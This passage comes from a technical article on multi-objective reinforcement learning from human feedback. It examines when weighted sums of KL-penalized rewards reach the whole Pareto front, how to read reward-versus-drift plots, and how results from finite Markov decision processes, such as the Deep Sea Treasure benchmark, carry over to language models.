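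Other mixtures can still be reached at any positive β, but the weights that select them move closer together as β shrinks. To make A three times as likely as B, the first weight must be 0.775 at β = 0.5 and 0.527 at β = 0.05. *Optimal Use of Preferences* concludes that when β is small and two sets of weights favour different responses, a model trained with the first set scores strictly worse under the second than a system that applies the second set when it picks a response.

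### Proposition 1 of SURF

Jiang and colleagues state both directions of the result in Proposition 1 of *SURF*. They assume what they call hidden convexity, meaning that some one-to-one reparameterization of the candidate solutions makes every cost strongly convex. In their application, the costs are the negated penalized rewards. Under this assumption, each choice of weights has a unique optimum, that optimum is Pareto-optimal, and every Pareto-optimal point is the optimum for some choice of weights.

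Jiang and colleagues cite three textbook results as proof. Theorem 3.5 in Ehrgott's *Multicriteria Optimization* (2005) establishes that the weights exist. In *On Supportedness-Promoting Image Space Transformations in Multiobjective Optimization*, Neussel and Stein (2025) restate it as saying that if a problem is convexlike, the points that some weighted sum selects are exactly the weakly Pareto-optimal ones. This alone does not rule out a weighted sum selecting dominated points. Proposition 3.9 in Ehrgott's book and Theorem 3.1.3 in Miettinen's *Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization* (1998) cover the direction from weights to optima. Miettinen's theorem, which Hamada and colleagues quote, is the converse proved above: if a weighted sum has a unique optimum, that optimum is Pareto-optimal.

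In decision processes with many states, the redescription is the occupancy measure, and Jiang and colleagues require every state to occur with at least some minimum frequency so that different policies have different occupancy measures. A single prompt needs no redescription. Their solution for that case is the softmax of ln π_ref + w·r/β. Softmax exponentiates a list of numbers and rescales the results to sum to one, so this is the tilt in different notation.

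Their assumption is stronger than the direct proof needs. It bounds how quickly the slopes of the costs can change, but the slope of the KL divergence becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero. Jiang and colleagues can still meet this condition because the optimal policies keep every action's probability away from zero. Eichfelder and colleagues use the term "hidden convex" differently, for a problem that is convexlike but not convex, whether or not a redescription exists.

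### Other penalties and reference models

Suppose that each reward has its own penalty strength, so that J_i = R_i − β_i K. Dividing each objective by its own β_i doesn't change which policies dominate which. The problem is then the original one, with rewards r_i/β_i and a common penalty strength of one, and the whole argument carries over. In terms of the original weights, the tilt is proportional to

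π_ref(y|x) · exp( w·r(x, y) / Σ w_i β_i )

Changing the weights now also changes how far the policy moves from the reference model. In the three-response example with β_1 = 0.5 and β_2 = 0.1, putting all the weight on the first reward gives A a probability of 0.696, while putting it all on the second gives B a probability of 0.997.

There is an exception at one end of the front when a reward has no penalty. If β_2 were zero, "always B" would be Pareto-optimal because only it maximizes the second reward, but it would not be a tilt because the formula would divide by zero. Weighted sums would still reach it, but with all the weight on an unpenalized reward, more than one policy could again tie for the maximum.

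A similar problem arises when the weights do not sum to one, as in the objective r_1 + λr_2 used in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026). With a fixed penalty strength η, this objective has the same optimum as a normalized weighted sum with penalty strength η/(1 + λ). Raising λ therefore shifts weight to the second reward and also weakens the penalty, so a sweep over λ does not trace the front for any single penalty strength.

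Each reward could also have its own reference model, for instance if separate teams had fine-tuned different starting points. Every J_i is still concave in the policy, so weights still exist for every Pareto-optimal policy. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) shows that a weighted sum of KL divergences from several references equals the divergence from a single combined reference, plus a term that does not depend on the policy. The combined reference is the weighted geometric mean of the originals, rescaled to sum to one. If one reference gives two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.5 each, the combined reference at equal weights is (0.75, 0.25), whereas the ordinary average would be (0.7, 0.3). The optimal policy is therefore the combined reference multiplied by exp(w·r/β) and rescaled, so changing the weights changes the combined reference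 as well as the combined reward.

If a single reference model gives a response zero probability, the result covers all policies over the remaining responses. In the three-response example, a reference model that never produced A would leave only B and C, and C would become the best response on the first reward. With several references, a response is excluded if any reference with positive weight gives it zero probability. If the references exclude different responses, the optimal policy can jump when a weight reaches zero, and the set of Pareto-optimal policies need not be connected. This problem does not normally arise with language models, because the softmax function that produces their token probabilities gives every token a positive probability.

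Other measures of drift can replace the KL divergence. One large family, the f-divergences, has the form Σ_y π_ref(y|x) f(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for some convex function f with f(1) = 0. Setting f(t) = t ln t gives the KL divergence. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that if f is strictly convex, the penalty is strictly convex in the policy. Then, as with KL, weighted sums reach every Pareto-optimal policy, each choice of weights has one optimum, and that optimum is Pareto-optimal.

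Only the formula changes. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) gives the optimal policy when f′, the derivative of f, is invertible and not defined at zero. In the present notation, it is

π_ref(y|x) · (f′)⁻¹( (w·r(x, y) − τ(x))/β )

where τ(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. For KL, the inverse of f′ is an exponential, and the expression reduces to the tilt.

*Offline Constrained RLHF* extends the solution to functions whose slope is finite at zero, such as f(t) = (t − 1)², which gives Pearson's divergence. Under such a penalty, a policy can assign a response zero probability. In the three-response example, with β = 0.2 and all the weight on the first reward, the Pearson penalty gives probabilities of (0.75, 0, 0.25), while the KL penalty gives (0.947, 0.006, 0.047).

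If f is convex but not strictly convex, the weights still exist, but several policies can again tie for the best score. One example is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. With β = 0.05 and equal weights, the optimal policies move all of C's probability to A and B, and any division of it between them scores the same. Every policy that gives C zero probability and A a probability between 1/3 and 2/3 is therefore optimal.

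## Three different fronts and how to read a reward plot

The result so far concerns penalized rewards at a fixed β, but papers on language models often plot raw rewards, and the same policies can look different on the two plots. A sweep over weights can trace a curve of raw rewards with a dent in the middle, which looks like the standard failure of weighted sums even when every policy on the curve is optimal. Readers therefore need to know how a plot accounts for drift from the reference model.

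### Three ways to account for drift

There are at least three reasonable ways to do this, and each gives a different Pareto front.

| Front | Objectives | Permitted policies | Sweep that covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | J_1 and J_2 at one β | All | Weights alone |
| Fixed budget | R_1 and R_2 | Those with K ≤ κ | Weights, with β changing to match |
| Drift as an objective | R_1, R_2 and −K | All | Weights and β independently |

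The previous sections dealt with the front for a fixed β. A fixed budget suits a developer who wants to stay within κ nats of the reference model but doesn't mind how much of that budget a policy uses. Because K is convex, mixing two policies within the budget gives another one within it, so the permitted raw reward vectors still form a convex set. The supporting hyperplane theorem again gives weights w for every point on the front. The policy at that point maximizes w·R subject to K ≤ κ, and by the theory of Lagrange multipliers it also maximizes w·R − βK for some β ≥ 0. If β is positive, that policy is a weighted tilt.

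The β that meets a given KL budget depends on the weights, so sweeping the weights at one β doesn't cover this front. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often adjust β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target, which amounts to setting a KL budget.

A loose budget creates an exception. In the three-response example, the even mixture of A and B has a K of 0.41 nats, so with equal weights a budget of 0.5 nats does not bind and β is zero. Every mixture of A and B that gives A a probability between about 0.29 and 0.71 is then on the front, and all of them have the same weighted sum of rewards. Tilts can get arbitrarily close to these mixtures but never equal them, because a tilt always gives C some probability.

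The third approach treats low drift as a goal in its own right. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes even single-reward RLHF this way, as raising the reward while lowering the KL divergence. With two rewards there are then three objectives, each with its own weight. Dividing by the weight on K, if it is positive, leaves the problem of maximizing λ·R − K, where

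λ = w/β

Here λ is a vector with one entry per reward, not the coin-toss probability of earlier sections. It can be any nonnegative vector, even if its entries don't sum to one, and λ = 0 gives the reference model. Each λ has a unique optimal policy, which is a tilt and is Pareto-optimal for the three objectives. The only Pareto-optimal policies this misses are those that need zero weight on K. "Always A" is one of them, since no other policy achieves R_1 = 1, and tilts only approach it as β goes to zero.

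With two rewards, λ is a point in a quadrant. Fixing β at 0.5 restricts λ to the straight segment from (2, 0) to (0, 2), and fixing the budget restricts it to a curve along which K is constant. Treating drift as an objective lets λ range over the whole quadrant.

### The log-partition function

A single function of λ gives the rewards and the drift of every tilt. It is the logarithm of the normalizing sum in the tilt formula, averaged over prompts:

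A(λ) = average over prompts x of ln Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp( λ·r(x, y) )

The derivative of A(λ) with respect to λ_i is the tilt's average score on reward i, so the gradient ∇A(λ) is the vector of average raw rewards. The Hessian, or matrix of second derivatives, is the covariance matrix of the rewards across the tilt's responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts.

The drift follows from the tilt formula, which makes ln(π_w/π_ref) equal to λ·r minus the logarithm of the normalizing sum. Averaging over the tilt's responses gives

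K = λ·∇A(λ) − A(λ)

In the three-response example, λ = (2, 0) makes the exponentials 7.389 for A, 1 for B and 2.226 for C. Their average is 3.538, so A(λ) is 1.264. The raw reward R_1 is 0.780, and K is 2 × 0.780 − 1.264 = 0.296 nats.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) uses the single-reward version of this formula to estimate, before any training, the best achievable trade-off between reward and drift. The method is to draw responses from the reference model, score them, and replace the averages in the formulas with sample averages. It also works for several rewards. Once each sample is scored on every reward, we can estimate R and K for any λ and so sketch all three fronts. The estimates get worse as drift grows, because responses typical of a tilted policy with a drift of K nats are roughly e^K times rarer in samples from the reference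 model than in samples from that policy. This factor is about 20 at 3 nats and about 22,000 at 10 nats.

The formula for K also shows how reward and drift change together. For a small change in λ, two of the terms cancel, and the change in K equals λ times the change in R. Multiplying by β gives

w · (change in R) = β · (change in K)

If K stays constant, the weighted raw reward has zero slope at that point, as it should where a line with weights w is tangent to the front. If K changes, the curve of raw rewards crosses that line at an angle and may not bulge outwards.

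### A dent made of optimal policies

The table shows two sweeps for the three-response example. One keeps β at 0.5, and the other adjusts β to keep K at 0.296. The weights (0, 1) give the same values as (1, 0) with the two rewards swapped.

| Weights | (R_1, R_2) at β = 0.5 | K at β = 0.5 | β that gives K = 0.296 | (R_1, R_2) at K = 0.296 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.780, 0.178) | 0.296 | 0.500 | (0.780, 0.178) |
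| (0.75, 0.25) | (0.643, 0.304) | 0.092 | 0.266 | (0.779, 0.183) |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.542, 0.401) | 0.019 | 0.126 | (0.768, 0.203) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.471, 0.471) | 0.004 | 0.035 | (0.497, 0.497) |

At β = 0.5, the two ends of the curve are (0.780, 0.178) and (0.178, 0.780), and their midpoint is (0.479, 0.479). The policy for equal weights gets only (0.471, 0.471), which is below the midpoint on both rewards. The sweep has still reached the policies in this part of the curve, and each is the best policy for its weights. A reader who saw only the raw rewards might think that the front is dented and that weighted sums will miss part of it.

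The penalized rewards show no dent. At the ends they are about (0.632, 0.030) and (0.030, 0.632), and in the middle they are about (0.469, 0.469), which is higher in both coordinates than the midpoint between the ends, (0.331, 0.331).

The two plots differ because the policies drift from the reference model by very different amounts. With all the weight on the first reward, the responses score 1, 0 and 0.4, so the policy gains a lot by favouring A. With equal weights, they score 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The two rewards' opposing preferences largely cancel, so the policy has little to gain by moving and stays close to the reference model. Its K is about a seventieth of the K when all the weight is on one reward.

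A coin toss between the two end policies would reach the midpoint of their raw rewards. But as the previous section showed, its penalized reward is lower than that of the equal-weight policy, because its K is 0.037, compared with 0.004 for the equal-weight policy.

A developer with a KL budget of 0.296 nats can do better than either by lowering β to about 0.035 at equal weights. This gives (0.497, 0.497), well above the midpoint, so the curve bulges outwards, as it must by the convexity argument. The policy with rewards (0.471, 0.471) is not on this front because it uses almost none of the budget.

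Unequal drift doesn't always produce a dent. If response C earned (0.6, 0.6) instead of (0.4, 0.4), the sweep at β = 0.5 would give (0.538, 0.538) at equal weights, above the midpoint of (0.528, 0.528). But exact optima can't form a dent without unequal drift, because optima with the same K all lie on the front for that budget.

### Two rewards that agree but differ in scale

A fixed-β sweep can look even worse when the rewards agree. Suppose a prompt has one good and one bad response, and the reference model gives each probability 1/2. The first reward scores them 1 and 0. The second reward is three times the first, so it scores them 3 and 0. With β = 0.5, three choices of weights give the following results.

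| Weights | R_1 | R_2 | K (nats) | J_1 | J_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.881 | 2.642 | 0.328 | 0.717 | 2.478 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.982 | 2.946 | 0.603 | 0.680 | 2.645 |
| (0, 1) | 0.998 | 2.993 | 0.676 | 0.660 | 2.655 |

In raw reward, the policy in the bottom row dominates the other two. A plot of R_1 against R_2 would show a line rising to the right, with only its endpoint undominated. In penalized reward, all three policies are Pareto-optimal, since J_1 falls as J_2 rises.

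These policies differ only in how far they pursue the same goal. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, as *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) also notes, so training on the second reward with β = 0.5 is the same as training on the first with β = 0.167. Moving weight to the second reward only lowers the effective β, which lets the policy drift further from the reference model. At a fixed KL budget, one policy is best on both rewards, so the front is a single point.

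The covariance matrix shows when this happens more generally. At a fixed β, moving a small amount of weight ε from the second reward to the first changes the raw rewards by

R_1: ε · (Var(r_1) − Cov(r_1, r_2)) / β
R_2: ε · (Cov(r_1, r_2) − Var(r_2)) / β

If the covariance of the two rewards is larger than the variance of the first, both raw rewards fall. Perfect copies are an extreme case, but strongly correlated rewards on different scales can behave the same way. This is one reason to check the scales of the reward models before interpreting dominated points.

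If two rewards are independent across the reference model's responses to each prompt, they stay independent under every tilt, because the exponential splits into one factor for each reward. Their covariance is then zero, so moving weight from the second reward to the first raises R_1 and lowers R_2. At a fixed β, no exact optimum would dominate another in raw reward.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) presents MAESTRO, a method that trains one model that takes the weights as part of its prompt. On a summarization task, many of the points from the paper's sweep are dominated by others. The paper attributes this to the two reward models scoring responses almost independently, which leaves little trade-off to trace. Near-independence may well mean that some responses do well on both rewards, but it would not by itself make exact fixed-β optima dominate one another. Imperfect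 training or measurement noise seems a more likely explanation.

### What a plot has to report

To interpret a dent, a reader needs the weights, β, K and the raw rewards for each point. The rewards must be the ones used in training, on the same scale. The reader can then calculate the penalized rewards and check whether the dent remains.

There is also a direct test. Take a model m, trained with weights w and penalty strength β, whose raw rewards fall below the line between two other models. Let R_mid be the midpoint of the other models' raw rewards, and let K_avg be the average of their drifts. A fair coin toss between them earns R_mid with a drift of at most K_avg. If m really is optimal for its weights, it must score at least as well as the coin toss, and so

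w·(R_mid − R_m) ≤ β (K_avg − K_m)

In the three-response example, the left side is 0.008 and the right side is 0.5 × (0.296 − 0.004) = 0.146, so the dent is consistent with optimal training. If all three models had the same K, the right side would be zero and any dent would show that m was not optimal. The other two models can come from any training method and any β, because an optimal m has to do at least as well as every possible policy. The same test works for other points on the line if we weight the averages by the coin's probabilities instead of equally.

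If a dent fails the test and is larger than the sampling error in the rewards and in K, it shows that the model fell short of the optimum for its reward weights. Either training stopped too early or the network could not represent the optimal policy. Weighted sums can still reach every part of the front, as long as every distribution over responses is available.

The value of β does not determine K, which varies by a factor of about seventy at β = 0.5 in the example. A target for K is more informative, but only if it applies separately at each choice of weights. When one model is used for all weights, a controller can keep the average K at its target while K is much higher at some weights than at others.

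### What published plots show

Work on single rewards has long treated drift as part of the result. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) notes that a slightly higher reward is not necessarily desirable if it comes with a much higher KL divergence. It plots reward against K for 22 training runs, with targets for K from 3 to 12 nats in one method and values of β from 0.05 to 5 in another. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) also varies the penalty coefficient and finds nearly identical curves for its own algorithm and for PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF.

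A plot of reward against KL divergence can show whether a policy gained reward simply by drifting further, which average rewards can't show. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average reward of 9.07 for PPO and 9.52 for a variant with a second KL penalty. In the paper's plot, the variant earns more than PPO at the same KL divergence, so its gain doesn't come simply from drifting further.

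Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare trained models with the estimated theoretical limit. On a safety task and a summarization task, checkpoints from PPO and the related algorithm GRPO earned substantially less reward than the limit for their drift. Picking the best of N responses from the reference model came close to the limit. A dent in a plot of PPO-trained models could therefore come from the training algorithm alone.

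*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the most complete example here with several rewards. It compares reinforcement learning on a weighted sum with MODPO, which trains directly on preference pairs and has the same optimal policies in theory. The paper counts low KL divergence as an extra objective and plots the two rewards against each other and each against K. Labels give each point's weights, darker shading marks higher drift, and the safety task has separate plots for β = 0.1 and β = 0.5. The plots show, for example, that MODPO's larger advantage at β = 0.5 comes with slightly more drift. However, they leave out results that are not on any of the fronts, so they cannot show how often training produced a dominated model.

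Jiang and colleagues score their summarization models both with and without the KL term. They measure hypervolume, the area of the region that a set of points dominates down to a fixed reference point. With the penalty, their method for choosing weights scores 4.03 and evenly spaced weights score 3.76. Without it, the scores are 4.24 and 4.00. The gap is similar on both fronts, 0.27 and 0.24, but both gaps are smaller than the standard deviations across evaluation batches, which are at least 0.30.

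Lee and colleagues define their objectives as raw expected rewards and plot fronts over eleven choices of weights. Their training settings include a KL coefficient of 0.2 and a target KL of 3. To interpret a dent in a front, a reader would need to know the drift at each choice of weights, which these settings do not determine, for the reasons above.

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) plots a KL-regularized policy and its reference model against a Pareto frontier in reward space. If such a frontier is computed without the KL penalty, an optimal regularized policy should fall short of it. In the three-response example, the optimal policy for equal weights at β = 0.5 earns 0.471 on each reward, while the front without a penalty passes through (0.5, 0.5). This gap comes from the KL penalty and isn't evidence of a flaw in the weighted sum.

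A plot's axes can also differ from the rewards used in training. In their work on dynamic reward weighting, Lu and colleagues train models to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly, then plot checkpoints by accuracy, response length and clarity. Training uses a rule-based conciseness reward of 0 or 1, but the plots show the average number of tokens. Two models can earn the same conciseness reward with different average lengths, so a dent along the length axis need not correspond to a dent in the rewards that the weighted sum combines.

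## What weighted sums miss in finite-state decision processes

The warning about weighted sums entered reinforcement learning through experiments in small simulated worlds, where an agent makes a series of choices and each choice can change the situation it faces next. The standard model of such a world is a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities for the next state given the current state and action. The agent receives rewards at each step, and a discount factor γ below one shrinks later rewards. In these experiments, weighted sums missed most of the Pareto front, but the agents followed deterministic policies. The finding does not carry over to policies that may randomize.

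### A submarine and ten treasures

Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008), in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, argued that combining objectives into one score is fundamentally limited as a way to find Pareto-optimal policies. They provided three test problems with known Pareto fronts. Vamplew and other co-authors also created Deep Sea Treasure, which became one of the field's most popular tests.

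A submarine starts at the top left of a grid and moves one cell at a time. Ten treasures lie on the seabed, and the more valuable ones are further away. A dive ends when the submarine reaches a treasure. The two objectives are to maximize the treasure's value and to minimize the number of steps. The first two columns of the table list the shortest route to each treasure.

| Treasure value | Steps | Average treasure from a coin toss with the same average steps |
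|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 14.7 |
| 3 | 5 | 28.3 |
| 5 | 7 | 42.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 48.8 |
| 16 | 9 | 55.7 |
| 24 | 13 | 83.0 |
| 50 | 14 | 89.8 |
| 74 | 17 | 110.3 |
| 124 | 19 | 124 |

None of the ten routes dominates another, so all ten are Pareto-optimal among deterministic policies. Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé (2013), in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested how many of them an agent could learn. Their agent used Q-learning, which estimates the reward that will follow each action in each state. It kept a separate estimate for each objective and treated the action with the highest weighted sum of estimates as the best. With weights ranging from 0 to 1, the agent learned only two of the ten routes, those to the nearest and furthest treasures. With the Chebyshev function, which scores an action by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, it learned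 eight.

The training had worked correctly, but no weights select the eight intermediate routes because they lie below the straight line from the nearest treasure to the furthest on a plot of treasure against steps. We can also predict where the agent should switch between those two treasures. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Van Moffaert and colleagues used, the nearest treasure has a discounted value of 1 and a discounted step penalty of 1, while the furthest has a value of 18.61 and a penalty of 8.65. The two routes therefore tie when the weight on steps is 0.697. In a sweep of eleven equally spaced weights, the agent changed routes between 0.6 and 0.7.

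Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, repeated the test with standardized software. The weighted sum again found two routes, but the Chebyshev function found only three. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of undominated value vectors for each action instead of using weights, found nine. The route it missed leads to the treasure worth 24. After discounting, that route yields 6.78 with a time penalty of 7.46, while the route to the treasure worth 16 yields 6.89 with a penalty of 6.13. The missing route is therefore dominated, so Pareto Q-learning found every deterministic route on the discounted front.

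### The dent belongs to deterministic policies

The last column of the table shows the result when the submarine's operator tosses a biased coin before each dive to choose between the nearest treasure and the furthest. The direct route to the treasure worth 50 takes 14 steps. Going for the furthest treasure with probability 13/18, and for the nearest otherwise, also takes 14 steps on average but brings back an average of 89.8. Once randomizing is allowed, all eight of the routes that the weighted sum missed are dominated in this way, and the front is the straight line between its two ends.

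These are averages, and any single dive brings back either 1 or 124. An operator who needs a medium-sized treasure every time has good reason to prefer the direct route. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) gives a more serious example, in which a doctor may think it wrong to choose a patient's treatment by tossing a coin.

According to the survey, if the user's goal is a weighted sum, or if the agent may randomize, it is enough to find an optimal deterministic policy for each choice of weights. Choosing between those policies at random gives the rest of the front. The full deterministic front, including the points that no weighted sum reaches, is necessary only when the goal may be nonlinear, policies must be deterministic, and the user wants a range of policies. Roijers and colleagues credit the method of randomizing between policies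 to a 2009 paper by Vamplew and others, published a year after the original warning.

A deterministic agent can sometimes do without randomization by varying its actions over time. In an example the survey adapts from White (1982), a single state has three actions, with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Always taking the third action is Pareto-optimal among policies that always take the same action. But an agent that alternates between the first two actions does better on both objectives if γ is above 0.5.

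### Averaging actions and averaging outcomes

The operator tosses the coin once per dive. Tossing a new coin at every step gives a very different result. Suppose one policy always moves down and reaches the nearest treasure in one step, while another moves right along the surface to the last of the ten columns, then down, and reaches the furthest treasure in 19. If we average their action probabilities evenly, the submarine moves down with probability 1/2 in each of the first nine columns, so it reaches the last column in only one dive out of 512. On average it brings back treasure worth 2.96 in 2.93 steps, whereas with a single toss before each dive it brings back 62.5 in 10 steps.

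The difference arises because the chance of reaching the last column is a product of nine probabilities, one for each move right, and averaging two such products does not give the product of the averaged probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* has a two-step example in which the expected reward contains the product of the action probabilities in two states.

Occupancy measures avoid the products. The occupancy measure of a policy is the set of numbers

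μ(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t · P(the agent is in state s at step t and takes action a)

with one number for each state and action. The expected reward on objective i is Σ μ(s, a) r_i(s, a), which is linear in μ. The restrictions on μ are linear too. No entry can be negative, and every state s′ must satisfy

Σ_a μ(s′, a) = p_0(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s, a) μ(s, a)

where p_0(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. In words, the discounted visits to a state equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. Any average of two occupancy measures also satisfies these conditions, so some policy produces it. To find that policy, we divide each entry by the total for its state:

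π(a|s) = μ(s, a) / Σ_b μ(s, b)

For the submarine, we can leave out the discounting because every dive ends. Both policies visit the starting cell, so averaging their frequencies equally gives a new policy that takes each policy's move there with probability 1/2. Only the second policy reaches the second column, so from there the new policy always moves right. One random choice in the starting cell therefore reproduces the operator's coin toss without any memory of how the coin landed.

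A finite set of linear conditions like these defines a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners. Each corner is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy. Because rewards are linear in μ, the achievable reward vectors also form a convex polytope. Deterministic policies achieve all its corners, and stochastic policies fill in the rest. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves that memoryless policies can achieve every reward vector that policies with memory can, and that every Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some set of strictly positive weights. Strictly positive weights suffice here because the faces are flat. With a KL penalty, the front is curved, and the points at its ends require a weight of zero.

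### Why learners fail on a convex front

Weighted sums often work poorly in practice even when the achievable set is convex, and Lu, Herman and Yu explain why. They first show that the values of stationary policies (those that depend only on the current state) form a convex set, correcting a belief they trace back more than a decade that the shape is irregular. Earlier convexity proofs had covered policies with memory and random choices between deterministic policies.

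The convexity result mentioned earlier is their Proposition 3, which holds whether the agent starts in a fixed state or a random one. The main proof adjusts the policy in several states at once. Unless a policy is optimal for some weights, positive or negative, small adjustments of this kind can move its value vector in any direction. The value vector can therefore move along the straight line between two achievable vectors without leaving the achievable set. A second proof uses occupancy measures, whose convexity Kallenberg showed in 1983. Proposition 4 states that a policy that is optimal for strictly positive weights is Pareto-optimal, and that every Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some nonnegative weights that are not all zero.

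Their running example has two states and two actions. In state s_0, action a_0 gives rewards (1, 5) and a_1 gives (5, 1). In state s_1, a_0 gives (10, 1) and a_1 gives (5, 2). With either action, the agent stays in its current state with probability 1/2, and γ is 0.5. Because actions don't affect the next state, averaging action probabilities also averages the values in this special case. The table gives the value of each deterministic policy starting from s_0 and the weights that select it.

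| Action in s_0 | Action in s_1 | Value from s_0 | Weight on the first reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a_0 | a_1 | (4, 8.5) | Below 1/6 |
| a_0 | a_0 | (6.5, 8) | Between 1/6 and 1/2 |
| a_1 | a_0 | (12.5, 2) | Above 1/2 |
| a_1 | a_1 | (10, 2.5) | None |

Like the submarine's intermediate routes, the last policy is dominated only by stochastic policies. For example, randomizing between the second and third policies achieves (10, 4.5). The front consists of two straight edges that join the first three policies, so almost every Pareto-optimal policy is stochastic.

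Lu, Herman and Yu give two reasons why learning algorithms fail to find these stochastic policies. First, most algorithms favor deterministic policies, which can only reach the corners. Second, the optimum is numerically unstable. Policies away from the corners are optimal only at the weights 1/6 and 1/2, and at each of these a whole edge of policies ties for the maximum. A tiny error in the weight, or in the estimated value of an action, is enough to move the optimum from one corner to another.

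Both problems disappear when the reward for every objective includes, at each step, the strongly concave term described earlier, such as the entropy of the action probabilities, multiplied by a strength α. By Proposition 5, each set of weights then has exactly one optimal value vector, this vector changes continuously with the weights, and every Pareto-optimal vector of the modified problem is optimal for some weights. In the two-state example, raising the first weight from 0.45 to 0.55 without the extra term switches the probability of a_0 in s_0 from 1 to 0. With an entropy term and α = 0.5, the probability falls from 0.69 to 0.31. However, the Pareto front is now that of the modified rewards, and a larger α moves it further from the original. A KL penalty has the same drawback, with β in place of α.

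The paper turns this idea into an algorithm called CAPQL, which trains one policy network that takes the weights as input. On the two-state example, the same method without the entropy term learned values that fluctuated erratically around the corners. Most of the fluctuation disappeared at α = 0.1, and the learned values were almost exactly right at α = 0.5.

The larger experiments used four bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo: Hopper, Walker2D, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. The standard reward for these tasks adds up several components, such as forward movement, a penalty for using the motors and, for three of the four, a bonus for staying healthy. Lu, Herman and Yu treated each component as a separate objective. They trained every method five times and tested it on ten randomly drawn sets of weights. On all four bodies, CAPQL outperformed three rival methods based on weighted sums, and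 its results varied far less between runs than those of the strongest comparable rival. On Hopper, a larger α generally made learning faster and more stable, but performance after training dropped at α = 0.8.

These experiments are better evidence of stable training than of full coverage of the front. They measured average weighted reward, and all the weights lay within 22.5 degrees of equal weighting. Two of the three competing algorithms were also limited to a few fixed levels for each motor command, while CAPQL could use any value. The evidence for coverage comes from the two-state example, where the learned values traced the whole front.

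Even there, the result depends on judging policies from a single starting point. Consider the policy that picks each action with probability 1/2 in both states. From s_0 it earns (8.25, 5.25), while another policy earns (8.25, 6.25), so the first policy is dominated and no weights select it. But suppose a change counts as an improvement only if it lowers neither reward from either starting state. To improve both rewards from s_0, a change must raise the probability of a_0 in s_0 by at most 0.42 times as much as in s_1. To improve both from s_1, it must raise that probability in s_0 by at least 0.75 times as much as in s_1. No change does both, so the policy is Pareto-optimal under this stricter test. The test in effect has four objectives, two for each starting state, so two weights are not enough. Two weights are also not enough for a language model if a developer wants a separate average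 for each type of prompt.

### Moving from corner to corner

An alternative to sweeping over weights is to move between neighboring corners of the polytope. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove that policies at neighboring corners almost always differ in just one state. In the table above, the first and second policies differ only in s_1, and the second and third only in s_0.

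Their algorithm solves one weighted problem to find a first corner. It then evaluates every policy that changes the action in one state, discards the dominated ones, and works out which faces around the corner belong to the front. It repeats these steps at each new corner on those faces, running one round for each deterministic policy on the front. With two objectives, joining neighboring corners by straight lines gives the whole front. With three or more, the corners alone are not enough to determine which of them share a face, so a list of the policies found by a weight sweep would still not describe the whole front.

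*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) extends the geometry to processes that run forever and are judged by average cost per step. It shows that any point on an edge can be reached by randomizing in only one state, and it gives a formula for the probability, which depends on how often each policy visits that state. Suppose the submarine returns to the start after every dive, and its operator wants it to spend half its time on one-step dives and half on 19-step dives. It must choose the short dive with probability 0.95. If it chose each kind equally often, it would spend 95% of its time on long dives. With K objectives, mixing at most K deterministic policies is enough to reach any point on the front.

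The geometry also explains a result that Shah and Jeewa count against weighted sums. In a second test with three objectives, 64 sets of weights led to only about a dozen distinct solutions. They describe the remaining runs as wasted computation. Those runs were redundant, but even perfect training can produce this redundancy, because each corner is optimal for a range of weights.

### A response as a path through a tree

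A language model also moves through states as it generates text. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and together they determine the next state. Since the text only gets longer, exactly one path leads to each state, and the states for each prompt form a tree.

Without discounting, the occupancy measure of a token at a given state is the probability that the model receives that prompt, writes the text so far and then writes that token. For the final token of a response, this is the frequency of the prompt times the probability of the whole response. The distribution over complete responses therefore contains the same information as the occupancy measure, so we can treat a response as a single action and get a convex set of raw rewards directly. The corners of the polytope correspond to policies that always give the same response to the same prompt.

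Dividing each frequency by the total for its state gives the earlier rule for mixing two language models token by token, which weights each model by how likely it was to have generated the text so far. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves that the same method works for any finite process in which the policy has access to the full history.

The weighted tilt has a token-by-token form too. For any partial text h, including the prompt, let

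V(h) = β ln( average of exp(w·r/β) over the reference model's completions of h )

The tilt then gives the next token a the probability

π_w(a|h) = π_ref(a|h) · exp( (V(ha) − V(h))/β )

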